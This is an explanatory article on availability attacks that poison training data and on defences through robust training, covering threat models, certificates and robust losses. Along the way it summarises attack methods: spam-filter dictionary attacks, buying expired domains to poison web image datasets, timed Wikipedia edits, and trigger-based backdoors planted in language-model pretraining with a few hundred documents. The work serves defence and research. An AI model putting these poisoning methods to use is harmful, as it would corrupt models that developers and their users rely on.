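# Robust training against availability attacks: reduced-influence losses, trimming and randomised smoothing

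## What an availability attack is and what robust training changes

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data to harm the model trained on it. Attackers can do this because developers often gather training examples from sources they do not control, such as incoming email or files that strangers upload. An availability attack, which many authors call indiscriminate poisoning, is data poisoning meant to degrade the model's general performance, to the point where its users might be better off without it. One defence is robust training, which changes the learning algorithm so that a limited number of corrupted points can do only limited damage.

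The term "availability attack" comes from computer security, where an attack on availability denies legitimate users a service, and an attack on integrity makes a system misbehave in a way that suits the attacker while everything else runs normally. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks along these lines. In an availability attack, the attacker wants errors on clean test inputs and does not much care which ones, while in targeted poisoning the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants training examples that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger, and carry a label the attacker chose. The trained model then tends to give that label to any input containing the trigger.

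Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran an availability attack and a backdoor attack on the same classifier. They trained logistic regression on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST benchmark, and it classified 90.05% of the clean test images correctly. For the availability attack, they gave a random fifth of the training images wrong labels, and accuracy fell to 83.00%. For the backdoor attack, they stamped a small white square on a fifth of the training images and relabelled those as zeros. The model then classified 98.84% of stamped test images as zeros, but its accuracy on clean images fell only to 89.80%, so someone checking only clean accuracy would notice the wrong labels and miss the backdoor.

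### Two early cases

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted Polygraph, a program that compared suspicious network traffic and extracted the byte strings common to all copies of a worm, so that firewalls could block the worm. Its designers had reported that it coped when 80% of the traffic pool was ordinary noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues rebuilt the program and simulated a worm that sent one decoy with each copy of itself, making the pool 50% noise. Of Polygraph's three types of signature, the one based on word-like statistics failed in 90% or 100% of runs, depending on the decoys. All three failed together in only 20% or 44% of runs, rising to 85% or 62% with two decoys per copy. So 50% noise made the program unreliable but did not disable it every time. The designers' test with ordinary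 noise was therefore a poor guide to how Polygraph would handle noise chosen by an attacker.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns these messages as spam, but then counts ordinary words against legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. Nelson and colleagues point out that 1% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the planted messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

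Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, lists three: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; mass mailings aimed at Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which gave attackers a way to tamper with their training data.

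### Why an average is so easy to move

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, written θ, that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $n$ is the number of training points, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one of those points. Linear regression usually uses the squared error. Other models use other losses, but most still average them over the training points.

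A very simple model represents a set of sensor readings by a single number θ, with loss $(\theta - y)^2$ for each reading $y$. The mean of the readings minimises the average loss. Nine readings of 10 have a mean of 10. If an attacker adds a tenth reading of 1,000, the sum rises from 90 to 1,090 and the mean rises to 109, which is far from both the honest readings and the planted one.

This happens because the slope of the loss makes each reading pull θ towards itself with a strength proportional to its distance, and θ settles where the pulls cancel. At 109, the nine honest readings are each 99 below, for a total of 891, and the planted reading is 891 above. The minimisation has worked correctly, since the average loss is 88,209 at 109 and would be 98,010 at the honest answer of 10.

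In general, if $n$ honest readings have mean $\mu$ and the attacker plants one reading $z$, the new mean is

$$\mu + \frac{z-\mu}{n+1}$$

By choosing $z$, the attacker can move the mean to any value. Adding honest data reduces the effect of a fixed planted value. Among 999,999 honest readings of 10, for example, a reading of 1,000 shifts the mean by less than 0.001. But an attacker who can choose any number restores the shift of 99 by planting 99,000,010.

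Limiting the values themselves does help. If the system rejects any reading outside the range 0 to 20, a single planted reading can push the mean of the original ten no higher than 11. Real pipelines often have such limits, and an attacker who faces one needs more points rather than more extreme ones. A penalty on large parameters, which many training methods add to the average loss, helps less. Adding $\lambda\theta^2$ to the objective divides the answer by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the poisoned answer drops from 109 to 54.5, but the clean answer also drops from 10 to 5, and the attacker can still reach any value by planting a larger reading.

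Logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an input belongs to a class, is still vulnerable to points with very large inputs. A point's influence on the parameters is its input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. The gap can never exceed 1, but the product can be very large if the input is.

An attacker can do harm without planting extreme values. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked a regression model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They planted only points within the range of the real data, yet the attack changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients, by an average of 93.49%.

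### The attacker's problem

An attacker who plants points has to think about two things at once: what the learner will do with a given set of planted points, and which set leads the learner to the worst result. Jagielski and colleagues write this as an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D', \hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

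The clean training set is $D$ and the planted points are $D_p$. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on both sets, with training objective $L$. The outer problem is to find the planted points that maximise the resulting model's error $W$ on clean data $D'$. In an availability attack, $W$ covers all kinds of clean data. The same formula describes a targeted attack if $W$ is measured only on the inputs the attacker cares about.

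The problem with ten readings can be solved by hand. The inner answer is $9 + z/10$, and its squared error against the honest value of 10 is $(z-10)^2/100$, which grows for as long as the attacker can raise $z$. For real models the problem is hard. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied a favourable case. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses their features, and the inner problem has exactly one solution, so they could replace it with the condition that its gradient is zero. On eight datasets, their method gave a much tighter upper limit on the possible damage than a more direct formulation, but proving that any particular attack was the worst possible remained difficult. They note that in earlier work on ridge regression, solvers had managed such proofs only for toy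 examples.

An attacker can succeed despite this difficulty, because an attack only has to do enough damage, not the maximum. Costa and colleagues used only a local search, and the attacks they found still reduced predictive performance on most of the eight datasets. A defender who tests a model against known attacks learns how much damage those attacks do, but cannot rule out worse ones. This is the main reason to want a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget.

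Attacks also differ in which part of a training point the attacker can change. Label flipping changes only the labels. It takes no skill, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may need a large share of the training set to work. Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random, which is a weak form of the attack. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful choice of flips, though finding that choice is computationally intractable. The drop from 90% to 83% therefore probably understates the damage that flipping a fifth of the labels can do.

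In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters inputs but has no control over labels. This is the realistic case when someone else does the labelling, such as when an attacker uploads a file to a malware database and antivirus software labels it. The SpamBayes attack was also clean-label, since every planted message really was spam. Much of the recent work assumes changes too small for a person to see. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an availability attack in that setting as a slight shift to each input, with a fixed limit on the change to any one feature, such that a network that fits the shifted data well performs badly on the original distribution. This attacker may alter every point slightly, whereas the spammer altered 1% of them heavily. A defence that relies on most points being unaltered gives no guarantee against small changes to every point, so a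 defender has to know which of the two threats a method was built for.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the learning algorithm. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model and see its replies. Papers use these terms inconsistently for attackers in between. Jagielski and colleagues call an attacker black-box if he lacks the training data but knows the features and the algorithm and can collect similar data. That attacker would be grey-box to Vassilev and colleagues, who also class the SpamBayes attack as white-box, although Nelson and colleagues say that the attacker may know nothing beyond the language the victim reads. The white-box assumption, however unrealistic, is the useful one for choosing a defence, because a defence that holds against an attacker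 who knows everything, including the defence itself, also holds against one who knows less.

### Where robust training sits among the defences

The two-level formula shows three points at which a defender can act. The defender can clean the combined data before the inner problem is solved, change the inner problem itself, or measure the error of the resulting model. These defences are called data sanitisation, robust training and performance monitoring, and the NIST taxonomy includes all three in its discussion of availability attacks. Cinà and colleagues count six families of defence, but four of them look for backdoors and triggers or repair a model that has them, so they help little when the model performs badly on everything.

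Monitoring is the cheapest defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks are usually detectable from standard performance metrics such as accuracy and precision, because they cause a large drop. They add that detecting an attack during testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing the damage in training. By then somebody has paid for the training run. If the model is already in service, a spam filter may have been hiding real mail, or a worm may have been spreading while the signature generator produced nothing useful. The drop also doesn't show which training points caused it, so retraining on the same data will bring it back.

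Performance metrics can also fail to reveal an attack. A team that trains its first model on poisoned data has no clean baseline for comparison, and if the test set comes from the same contaminated source, the model's measured performance is unreliable. Some models' scores also fall less than others'. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the score of the random forest that Khan and Abusaqer trained on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five other security agencies offer the sensible rule of thumb that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and gradual ones to data drift, in which a model performs worse as the world changes. But a patient attacker who adds a few poisoned data points before each retraining could also cause a gradual decline.

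Cleaning the data first avoids the late discovery, and the same guidance recommends doing it before every training run. Cleaning relies on poisoned points looking different from honest ones. Sometimes they do, and an email containing most of the dictionary should not be hard to spot. The decoys used against Polygraph were harder to detect, because attackers could give them the same byte frequencies as the worm. Perdisci and colleagues argue that no filter could separate the two without analysing what the traffic does.

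Robust training assumes that some bad points will get through. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, an eCampusOntario textbook chapter, points out that only a defender who controls the training can use it, so a firm that buys a finished model cannot. The boundary between robust training and sanitisation is not sharp. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trains the filter with and without each message and rejects the messages that make it worse, which the textbook classes as robust training and the NIST taxonomy classes as sanitisation. A workable distinction is that sanitisation settles the training set before the final model's training begins, whereas a robust method decides how much each point counts as part of that training.

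The defender can change the inner problem in several ways. One is to cap the loss, replacing the squared error with a measure under which a point's pull stops growing once the point lies far from the rest. Another is to drop points, leaving a set number with the largest losses or the oddest gradients out of each round of fitting. The defender can also train against the worst case, choosing the parameters that do best when the labels or inputs are as wrong as the attack budget allows. A fourth method is voting, in which the defender trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data and takes the majority's answer, so that a few corrupted points cannot overturn a clear result. Finally, the defender can clip gradients. Most large models learn in small steps, each of which adds up the pulls of individual points, and clipping shrinks any pull that exceeds a fixed length. With the slope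 of each reading's loss clipped at 1, the ten readings give an estimate of about 10.06, which stays the same if the attacker changes the 1,000 to a million.

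## Setting the attack budget and the guarantee to ask for

All of these methods depend on an attack budget, which is the number or fraction of training points that the attacker may corrupt, with any limit on how far each may change. A defender who drops the worst-fitting points must decide how many to drop, and one who wants a certificate must decide what budget it should cover. The budget can rarely be determined from the training data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows how to estimate an upper bound on the rate of label errors when they occur at random, but an attacker has no reason to corrupt points at random. The defender has to estimate the budget from who can write to each data source and how much they could add or alter before anyone noticed.

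A count of corrupted training points is not enough to define an attack budget. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe a budget by four limits: how many training points the attacker corrupts, how far each input may move, how far each label may change, and how far the attacker may alter the test input. The last limit is zero in an availability attack, where the attacker wants errors on clean inputs. The other three can differ widely between attacks, for example between the SpamBayes attack and one that slightly shifts every training image.

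### Adding points and replacing them

Statisticians often use a contamination model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each training point comes from the honest distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from a distribution $Q$ of the attacker's choosing with probability $\varepsilon$, so the learner sees draws from

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

The attacker in effect adds points and leaves the honest ones in place. Adding $m$ points to $n$ honest ones gives a contamination rate of $m/(n+m)$, so adding 100 points to 1,000 gives a rate of 9.1%, not 10%.

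Computer scientists more often study malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. The attacker gains control of each honest point independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and may replace it with anything, taking earlier points into account. In the strong contamination model, also called nasty noise, the attacker first reads the whole clean training set, then replaces whichever $\varepsilon$ share of it lets them do the most harm.

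A fraud detector might have 10,000 training records, 100 of them fraudulent, and face a contamination rate of 1%. Under strong contamination, the attacker can replace all 100 fraud cases, leaving the detector no examples of fraud to learn from. Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace only about one of them on average. An attacker who can only add records cannot remove any fraud cases, but can add a copy of each with the opposite label.

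*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much this matters in general depends on whether the learning algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one known distribution. If a fast algorithm that must work for every distribution can reach error $e$ under malicious noise, then some fast algorithm can reach about $e(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$ under strong contamination at the same rate. If the algorithm has to work for only one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fast algorithm can learn certain problems at some rate of malicious noise, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them under strong contamination at a thousandth of that rate. These problems are contrived, but they show that a proof for randomly placed corruption need not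 hold against an attacker who chooses which points to corrupt.

Attackers can add points through a public upload form, but they can replace points if they have write access to the database. A defender who cannot rule out such access should assume strong contamination.

### What a realistic attacker can reach

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much it would cost to control part of a dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. For FaceScrub, a 2014 face dataset, $1,000 would have bought control of at least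 0.61%, since older lists contain more expired domains. These attackers can replace the images but cannot change the captions, which serve as labels.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted checks that let downloaders detect changed images. The prices therefore apply to lists without such checks.

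Attackers can poison text data through Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. If they edit a page just before a snapshot, the snapshot keeps the edit even if moderators revert it minutes later. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that such edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models read. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training corpus.

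All these figures are shares, but the main finding of Souly and colleagues, from October 2025, is that for some attacks the share hardly matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, yet the effect was about equally strong in both. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger,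 and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

Souly and colleagues call this behaviour denial of service, but it is not an availability attack in the sense used here, because the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, as the attacker intended. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many documents would make a model worse in general. That number is probably much larger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so little in the training set contradicts the 250 documents. An attacker who wants bad answers to ordinary questions has to outweigh the clean examples that bear on those questions, and their number grows with the dataset.

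A small constant number of poisoned documents does not suffice for every backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 2026 follow-up, supports this caution with results from a 4-billion-parameter model that acts as an agent. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. With 50,000 poisoned documents it worked on 0.8%, and with 2,500 on 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but 2,500 is ten times the number that sufficed for a backdoor that produces gibberish.

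In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, a lower share of poison can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models to answer Michael in German. Adding clean examples weakened this behaviour when there were 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500 it survived dilution by as many as 400,000 clean examples, peaking at between 42% and 62% of responses. Yet one model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones never learned the behaviour.

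Attackers must also plant far more documents than end up in the training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus must therefore post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

An attack budget should include both the number of poisoned points and their share of the training data. For an availability attack on data from the open web, the evidence suggests a share below 1%. Where strangers supply most of the training data, as they did in Polygraph's traffic pool, the share can be many times larger.

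### What the guarantee should cover

The natural guarantee against an availability attack is a bound on the model's average error on clean data that holds whatever the attacker does within the budget. Sever, an algorithm that drops points with unusual gradients, has such a bound. These bounds often rely on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, which are hard to check when only contaminated data are available.

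A bound on parameter change limits how far the attacker can move θ. If every sensor reading must lie between 0 and 20, replacing $m$ of $n$ readings moves their mean by at most $20m/n$. Such a bound can also protect predictions. A linear classifier with weights $w$ labels an input $x$ by the sign of the score $w \cdot x$. If no attack within the budget can move the weights further than a distance $r$, the poisoned weights $\tilde w$ satisfy

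$$|\tilde w \cdot x - w \cdot x| \le \|\tilde w - w\|\,\|x\| \le r\|x\|$$

Every input whose score is further than $r\|x\|$ from zero keeps its label, and this holds for all such inputs at once. But parameters can sometimes move a long way without changing many predictions, especially in neural networks, and then the bound is too pessimistic to be useful.

A pointwise certificate covers the prediction on a single test input. Rose and Oprea's definition requires that prediction to stay the same for every training set the attacker could produce within the budget. The largest budget that meets this requirement varies from input to input and can be tiny. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found a handwritten 0 that an attacker could get classified as a 4 by relabelling two training images out of thousands. They also proved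 that finding the smallest number of labels an attacker must change is NP-complete, so in practice no known method is fast on large problems. They therefore compute a lower bound, which never overstates the true robustness but may understate it.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a spam filter that labels every email legitimate, whatever its training data, has a certificate for every email at every budget but catches no spam. The useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the given budget. Computing it requires correct test labels.

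A defender can compute a certificate even if the only training set available already contains the attacker's points. Let $D$ be the clean set and $\tilde D$ the set the defender holds, and suppose the attacker replaced at most $m$ points. Undoing the attack also means replacing at most $m$ points, so a certificate computed on $\tilde D$ with budget $m$ covers $D$. The model trained on $\tilde D$ therefore gives the same prediction as a model trained on $D$ would.

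If the attacker added points, undoing the attack means deleting them, so the certificate must cover deletions. If the attacker replaces another $m$ points after the defender has computed the certificate, the final training set may differ from $D$ in $2m$ points, so a budget of $m$ is no longer enough to cover the clean data.

### One attack for the whole test set

A common way to assess a model is to count the test inputs with pointwise certificates. This count is too pessimistic for an availability attack, because each certificate covers the worst attack on its own input, while a real attacker has to choose one corrupted training set for all the inputs.

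In a small example, a model is tested on three inputs and an attacker may corrupt one training point. Corrupting point A overturns only the first prediction, B only the second and C only the third. The number of predictions with a pointwise certificate is therefore zero, even though at least two predictions stay the same whichever point the attacker corrupts.

For $M$ test inputs, let $c_j(\tilde D)$ be 1 if training on $\tilde D$ changes the prediction on input $j$, and 0 if it does not. With both maxima taken over all training sets within the budget,

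$$\max_{\tilde D} \sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j(\tilde D) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{\tilde D} c_j(\tilde D)$$

The right side is the exact pointwise count, which is the number of predictions that at least one attack could change. The left side is the largest number that any single attack could change. A collective certificate proves that at least a stated number of the $M$ predictions survive any single attack within the budget, but it doesn't identify which ones. To get certified accuracy, the defender subtracts the most predictions that one attack could overturn from the number of correct predictions, then divides by $M$.

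*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes collective certificates for bagging, in which models trained on subsets of the data vote on each prediction, and reports that the pointwise count "often overly under-estimates" collective robustness. Collective certificates require more computation because finding the worst single attack is itself a hard optimisation problem. Pointwise certificates remain the right choice against targeted poisoning, where the attacker needs to change only one prediction.

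### Limits that no learner escapes

At some contamination rates, no defence can guarantee a low error, however large the training set. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the best-known limit of this kind in 1993, for malicious noise. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs, $u$ and $v$. Two candidate rules agree on $u$ and disagree on $v$, and one of them is the true rule. In clean data, $v$ appears with probability $a$. Whenever the attacker controls a training point, he replaces it with $v$ and the wrong label.

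The learner then sees $v$ with the right label with probability $(1-\varepsilon)a$ and with the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$. The two are equal when

$$a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At that value the training data look the same whichever rule is true. Any label the learner gives $v$ is wrong under one of the two rules, which produces an error of $a$. With a contamination rate of 10%, $a$ is one ninth. Of 1,000 training points, about 900 are honest, and 100 of those are $v$ with the right label, while the 100 planted points are $v$ with the wrong one. So no learner that gives each input a fixed label can guarantee an error below 11.1%. A developer who needs an error below 5% has to keep the contamination rate below 4.76%. The attacker in this proof only plants copies of one point, so the limit also holds in Huber's model.

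Strong contamination roughly doubles the error. If $v$ makes up $2\varepsilon$ of the clean data, an attacker who can pick which points to corrupt can relabel half of its appearances, changing nothing else, so that $v$ again appears equally often with each label. The error is then $2\varepsilon$, or 20% at a contamination rate of 10%.

Label errors at random points are much less harmful. If a rule's true error is $R$ and each training label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of

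$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)R$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a rule with a lower $R$ also has fewer disagreements, so with enough data the best rule still has the fewest. Diochnos shows that learning requires no more data if an attacker decides whether to flip the label at each randomly selected point. Learning becomes harder when the attacker can also select the points.

The limits of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $2\varepsilon$ assume fixed predictions. A learner that predicts the label of $v$ by tossing a coin is wrong only half the time under either rule. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) developed this idea into general algorithms whose error under malicious noise approaches half the Kearns–Li figure, or 5.6% at a contamination rate of 10%. Under strong contamination, the best achievable error is $1.5\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon$ if the learner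 knows how the inputs are distributed. Blanc also points out that the higher limits for fixed predictions come from a single input that appears many times. When no input has a high probability, fixed predictions can do about as well as random ones.

If some available rule fits the clean data perfectly, and there is enough clean and corrupted data together, choosing the rule that misclassifies the fewest training points attains the limits for fixed predictions. But Blanc, Huang and colleagues note that searching for this rule is typically too slow to carry out. Practical training minimises a smoother loss instead, and under many such losses a single point can count for far more than one mistake.

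The Kearns–Li limit is the same for every task, although some tasks are clearly easier to poison than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that depends on how much data a task needs. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict a given test input accurately. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned points in a training set of $N$, up to a constant factor. If 500 clean examples are enough for the task, the limit for a training set of 50,000 is on the order of 100 poisoned points. The intuition is that a random sample of 500 would then contain about one poisoned point, so the learner could no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

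The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove points. Wang and colleagues proved the limit for three kinds of problem and left the general case open. One of the three is pure memorisation, where $m$ equally common inputs have unrelated labels. A learner needs on the order of $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. Only about $N/m$ of the $N$ training points contain that input, so an attacker can defeat the learner on it by corrupting those points.

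But the conjecture is about one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it therefore overestimates availability attacks, because the points that ruin one prediction may not affect another. In the extreme case of memorisation, corrupting $N/m$ points ruins the prediction on one input, but ruining the predictions on all $m$ inputs takes a fixed share of the training set, however large $m$ is.

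## Loss functions that cap the influence of one point

A defender can limit the damage from one point by replacing the squared error with a loss under which a point's influence stops growing as its error grows, or falls to zero. Statisticians developed the theory of these losses in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly to handle faulty measurements, and they still compare methods by two measures from that period.

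The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced, gives an exact meaning to the influence of one point. Let $T$ be a method that turns a distribution of data $F$ into an estimate. Replace a tiny share ε of the data with copies of a single value $z$, and divide the change in the estimate by ε:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

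Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution that always produces $z$. For the mean, the influence function is $z-\mu$, which has no upper limit. A defender wants a method whose influence function stays below some limit wherever the attacker puts $z$.

The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of corruption. The breakdown point, which Hampel also introduced, describes resistance to heavier corruption. It is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that lets an attacker push the estimate arbitrarily far. A single planted point can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half. No sensible method can do better, because beyond one half the attacker's points outnumber the clean ones and could be mistaken for them.

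### Four losses for regression

The residual $r$ is the observed value minus the predicted one. The derivative of the loss with respect to $r$, usually written ψ, measures how strongly a point pulls on its own prediction.

| Loss | Formula | Derivative ψ | Pull at a long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\tfrac12 r^2$ | $r$ | Grows without limit |
| Absolute | $\lvert r\rvert$ | $+1$ or $-1$ | Stays at 1 |
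| Huber, threshold $h$ | $\tfrac12 r^2$ up to $\lvert r\rvert = h$, then $h\lvert r\rvert - \tfrac12 h^2$ | $r$, cut off at $\pm h$ | Stays at $h$ |
| Tukey biweight, threshold $c$ | $\tfrac{c^2}{6}\left[1-(1-r^2/c^2)^3\right]$ up to $\lvert r\rvert = c$, then $\tfrac{c^2}{6}$ | $r(1-r^2/c^2)^2$, then 0 | Returns to zero |

When the model is a single number $\theta$, the influence function is $\psi(z-\theta)$ divided by the average of $\psi'$ over the honest data (the absolute loss needs a slightly different formula because of its corner). The divisor does not depend on $z$, so the influence function has the same shape as $\psi$ and is bounded for every loss in the table except the squared loss.

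The ten sensor readings from the first section, nine of 10 and a planted one of 1,000, show what this buys. Under Huber's loss with a threshold of 1, the planted reading pulls θ upwards with a strength of 1, and each honest reading pulls it back with a strength of $\theta-10$. These balance when $9(\theta-10)=1$, which gives an estimate of about 10.11, compared with a mean of 109. The attacker gets the same 10.11 from any reading above about 11.1. (The first section's 10.06 corresponds to a threshold of one half, because the slope of the plain squared error is twice the residual.)

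The absolute loss returns the median, which is exactly 10. Tukey's loss with a threshold of 5 also returns 10, because a reading of 1,000 is far outside the threshold and has no influence on the estimate. But an attacker who knows the loss would do best to plant a reading of about 12.4, where Tukey's ψ peaks, which moves the estimate to 10.16. Losses of this kind protect best against absurd values, but an attacker can still shift the estimate with plausible ones.

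Huber's loss protects the estimate only while the planted readings are a minority. With $m$ of them far above the rest, the estimate is $10+m/9$, so eight raise it only to 10.89. Ten planted readings are a majority, and the estimate is then 0.9 below them, however high they are.

The thresholds are in the units of the residuals, so someone has to choose them. Statisticians commonly set $h$ to 1.345 times the spread of the honest errors and $c$ to 4.685 times. If the errors follow a normal distribution, either choice loses about as much accuracy as discarding 5% of the data. A lower threshold limits the attacker more but also loses more information from the honest points. The estimate of the spread must also resist corruption. The standard deviation of the ten readings is 297, almost all of it due to the planted one. Multiplying it by 1.345 gives a threshold of about 400, and Huber's estimate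 becomes 54.4.

### Leverage

The model so far had no inputs. In a regression, the attacker can also choose a point's input, and an extreme input gives the point extra influence, called leverage.

Take a model that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, a straight line through the origin. Nine honest points lie at $x=1$, $y=1$, so the right slope is 1. The attacker plants one point at $x=1000$, $y=0$. The squared loss gives

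$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{9}{9+1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000009$$

Huber's loss with a threshold of 1 gives exactly the same answer, because it equals the squared loss when every residual is below the threshold. At this slope, the planted point has a residual of about −0.009 and the honest points have residuals just under 1. The absolute loss does slightly worse, with a slope of exactly 0.

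A point's pull on the slope is $\psi(r)\,x$, the product of the capped residual and the input. When the line has the correct slope of 1, the planted point pulls with a strength of 1,000, while the nine honest points pull with a combined strength of at most 9. The fitted line therefore moves down to the planted point, which ends up with the smallest residual. Because capping the residual does not cap the influence, Huber's regression has a breakdown point of zero, even though the same loss has a breakdown point of one half when it estimates a single number. Methods that drop the worst-fitting points could also easily drop an honest point here, because the planted point's residual is so small.

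This also happens outside tiny examples. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) note in *Sever* that coordinated outliers often have lower loss under the fitted model than the real data do, and their experiments confirmed it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) write in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that robust regression methods from classical statistics also struggle with carefully crafted points.

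Limiting the inputs restores the cap, because if no input is longer than $R$, no point can pull harder than $hR$. If the system rejects any $x$ above 2 and the attacker plants $x=2$, $y=0$, the squared loss gives a slope of 0.69 and Huber's loss gives 0.78. Image models have such a limit built in, since pixel values have a fixed range, but a table of incomes or transaction amounts usually has none until someone imposes it.

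Tukey's loss has a further property that Huber's lacks: the loss itself, and not only its slope, has a maximum, $B=c^2/6$. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ points and training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss. For any other parameters $\theta^*$, including the best ones for the honest data,

$$\sum_{\text{honest}} \rho(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{honest}} \rho(\theta^*) + mB$$

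where ρ is each point's loss. The reason is that $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as $\theta^*$ on all the points together, and the planted points can account for a difference of at most $B$ each. If the attacker replaces $m$ honest points instead of adding new ones, the last term becomes $2mB$. The bound needs no limit on the inputs, so leverage cannot defeat it.

In the ten-point regression, a threshold of 5 gives $B=4.17$. A slope near 0 gives the nine honest points a total loss of 4.32, which exceeds $B$, and the loss over all ten points is lowest at a slope of exactly 1. At a threshold of 6, $B$ rises to 6 but the honest points' loss near slope 0 is only 4.38, and the minimum moves there. The protection can therefore depend on a small difference in the threshold, which the defender has to guess.

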